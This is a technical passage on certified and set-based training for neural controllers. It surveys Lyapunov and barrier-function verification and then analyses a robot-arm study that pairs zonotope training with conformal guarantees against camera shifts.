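A classifier's training loss cannot provide a general guarantee in this way. Even a bound loss low enough to prove robustness at every training image would not prove it for a new photograph, whose perturbation set generally lies outside the sets used in training.

The barrier conditions refer only to the unsafe set, the initial set and the zero-level set. The training sets cover all three completely, so the network does not have to generalise to unseen states. The input space of an image classifier cannot be covered this way. For a classifier of 784-pixel digit images, splitting each pixel's range in two would produce about $10^{236}$ boxes, and most would contain no recognisable digit, so they would have no correct label to verify.

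Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, also contrast small neighbourhoods around examples with an entire region. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which acts like an energy that must fall at every step until the system comes to rest. The training data are boxes that cover the whole region of interest. When a linear bound fails to prove the condition on a box, the program splits the box in two.

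On a simulated drone that has to estimate its own state, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to more than 20 million. After training, 6% of the boxes still had no proof, so a complete verifier had to finish the proof. It took 0.8 hours starting from the training boxes, but had not finished after 12 hours starting from scratch. Verifying the best earlier controller had taken 8.9 hours, for a guaranteed region only 1/164 as large. Covering the region therefore also works with linear bounds instead of zonotopes, although all the systems had at most eight dimensions.

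Verification during training is also older than the set-based version. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Wang, Knoedler and colleagues put branch-and-bound verification inside the training loop for functions that help a controller choose safe actions.

Certifying very large systems requires some special structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study systems in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. They train a barrier function that also never decreases as any part of the state rises, so its highest value over a box is at the top corner and its lowest is at the bottom corner. Evaluating those corners is enough to check the conditions on the whole box, without set propagation or relaxation error.

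They also prove that a training loss of zero certifies safety. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables in about 13 minutes, using a simulator in place of the system's equations. The method requires unsafe states to lie above some threshold, as with traffic density, and training may never reach zero loss.

### A robot with a shifting camera

Boxes cannot cover the input space of a robot that acts on camera images, so Huang and colleagues combined set-based training with a statistical guarantee. Their simulated robot arm uses images from a fixed camera, which vibration, heat or imperfect calibration can shift slightly out of position. They wanted to limit how much a small camera shift changes the commands sent to the arm.

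The policy passes images from two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist, through ResNet18, a standard image network. This gives 1,024 numbers, which a linear map reduces to 32. Huang and colleagues train the linear map so that its output changes little under image shifts, then freeze both the map and ResNet18. A smaller network converts the 32 numbers, the arm's own state and a description of the task into ten consecutive commands with seven values each.

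Huang and colleagues introduce sets only at the 32 numbers that the smaller network takes as input. They shifted the fixed camera by up to 1 degree and 1 mm and measured how much these numbers changed. For about 95% of the robot states they sampled, no number changed by more than 0.240. They therefore surround each training point with a box of radius 0.240 and pass the box through the smaller network as a zonotope. This network uses ReLUs instead of smooth activations to reduce the relaxation error.

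This works only if the interface is small. With set-based training applied directly to the 1,024 image features, the best policy completed the task in about half of its attempts, and policies with tighter limits on the width failed every time.

### Constraining the width

Instead of the F-radius, the training measures the largest half-width among the commands:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\nu} \max_j \; s_j \sum_k |G_{jk}|$$

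Here $s_j$ converts an output into the robot's command units, and $\nu$ is the length of the unperturbed command vector, which training treats as a constant. If $\bar\rho$ is the average width over a batch, the loss is

$$L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \max(0,\ \bar\rho - \rho_{\text{target}})$$

The imitation term trains the policy to copy demonstrations. After every step, the program changes $\lambda$ in proportion to $\bar\rho - \rho_{\text{target}}$, within fixed limits. The penalty strengthens while the sets are too wide and weakens once they meet the target, so unlike the F-radius penalty, it does not keep shrinking them.

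Huang and colleagues prove that, within the interface box, no command can differ from its unperturbed value by more than $2\rho\nu$. This result covers the smaller network but not the image encoder, because a shifted image can move the 32 numbers outside the box. In tests on new starting positions, all sampled changes stayed inside the box for 76% to 100% of the positions, depending on the random seed.

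### The statistical guarantee

The final guarantee comes from split conformal calibration, which uses measured errors to bound the error in a new case. For each of 200 starting positions of the robot, Huang and colleagues drew one random camera shift and recorded the largest change in any continuous command over 16 stored states. The 99% radius is the second largest of these 200 values.

If a new starting position and camera shift come from the same distribution, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the 201. It therefore has at least a 199/201 chance, just over 99%, of not exceeding the radius. The argument treats the policy as a black box, so it also covers the effect of the image encoder without analysing it.

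The 99% is an average over possible calibration samples. For a particular sample of 200, the true coverage can be lower, and there is about a 9% chance that it is below 98%. The guarantee also depends on the six camera shifts being independent and uniformly distributed within 1 degree or 1 mm, so it does not apply to a camera knocked 3 degrees out of place, or to one that always drifts towards the same corner of the permitted range. In the remaining 1% of cases, the guarantee sets no limit on the change.

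The test is also limited to stored states from two reference policies, and it changes only the camera view at each state. The radius therefore measures how much a shift changes one block of commands, but not how far the arm could drift as these changes accumulate or whether the arm would hit something.

### What the controlled test found

The main task was to put a bowl in a drawer and close it. All policies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the training objective. The consistency method trains the policy to give similar commands for the normal and shifted views. PGD training penalises the largest change an attack finds inside the same interface box. Each figure is a 99% radius in command units.

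| Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Consistency | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| PGD | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

Set-based training had the smallest radius with every seed. Each policy also had to pass a behaviour test by completing the task in at least 85% of 50 runs with the camera in place and at least 85% of 50 runs with it shifted. All the set-based policies passed, but the PGD policy from seed 1 failed. The two PGD policies that passed had radii 1.22 and 1.48 times those of set-based training.

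The ranking was the same under strong attacks inside the interface box, which changed the commands by 0.10 to 0.19 units after set-based training, 0.26 to 0.45 after PGD training and 0.62 to 0.76 after imitation alone. In image classification, by contrast, networks trained with TRADES resisted attacks better than those trained with the set-based method.

However, the comparison may be unfair to PGD training. Huang and colleagues say both methods use an identical adaptive penalty. If this includes the same target, the penalty put much less pressure on PGD training, because the change an attack finds is far smaller than the width of a zonotope and meets the target sooner. A lower target might reduce the PGD radius further, but it might also make more policies fail the behaviour test.

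After set-based training, the enclosures were still loose, typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find. The ratio was at least 500 for the other methods, so set-based training again made the network much easier to verify. But a radius calibrated from the enclosures would still be about 1.9, compared with 0.111 from direct measurement, so the useful guarantee comes from sampling. The policy trained by imitation alone also has a 99% guarantee, but with a larger radius.

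Training with realistic camera shifts achieved part of the same effect without sets. In a separate experiment, policies trained with simple image shifts had an average radius of 0.301. Switching to realistic camera shifts reduced it to 0.171, and adding set-based training reduced it to 0.101.

### Ten tasks

Huang and colleagues also compared set-based training with ordinary image augmentation on ten tasks, using one seed per task. Set-based training reduced the radius on nine tasks, and the median reduction across all ten was by a factor of about two. It passed the behaviour test on three tasks, compared with one for image augmentation.

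This difference in passes depends heavily on the threshold. The baseline failed two of the tasks by a single run each, completing 42 of 50 when it needed 43. With a threshold of 80%, each method passes three tasks, and with 70% the baseline passes four and set-based training three. On the drawer task, where the controlled test had favoured set-based training, its radius in this comparison was slightly larger than the baseline's (0.293 against 0.250).

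Averaged over all ten tasks, the baseline completed 67.4% of runs with the camera in place and 66.8% with it shifted, compared with 58.8% and 60.4% for the set-based policies. Shifts of this size hardly affected whether the robot finished its task, so there was little lost performance for robust training to recover. On several tasks, the set-based policies reacted less to the camera shift but were also worse at the task. On one that required putting two items in a basket, the radius fell from 0.132 to 0.048, but success with the camera in place also fell, from 60% to 30%.
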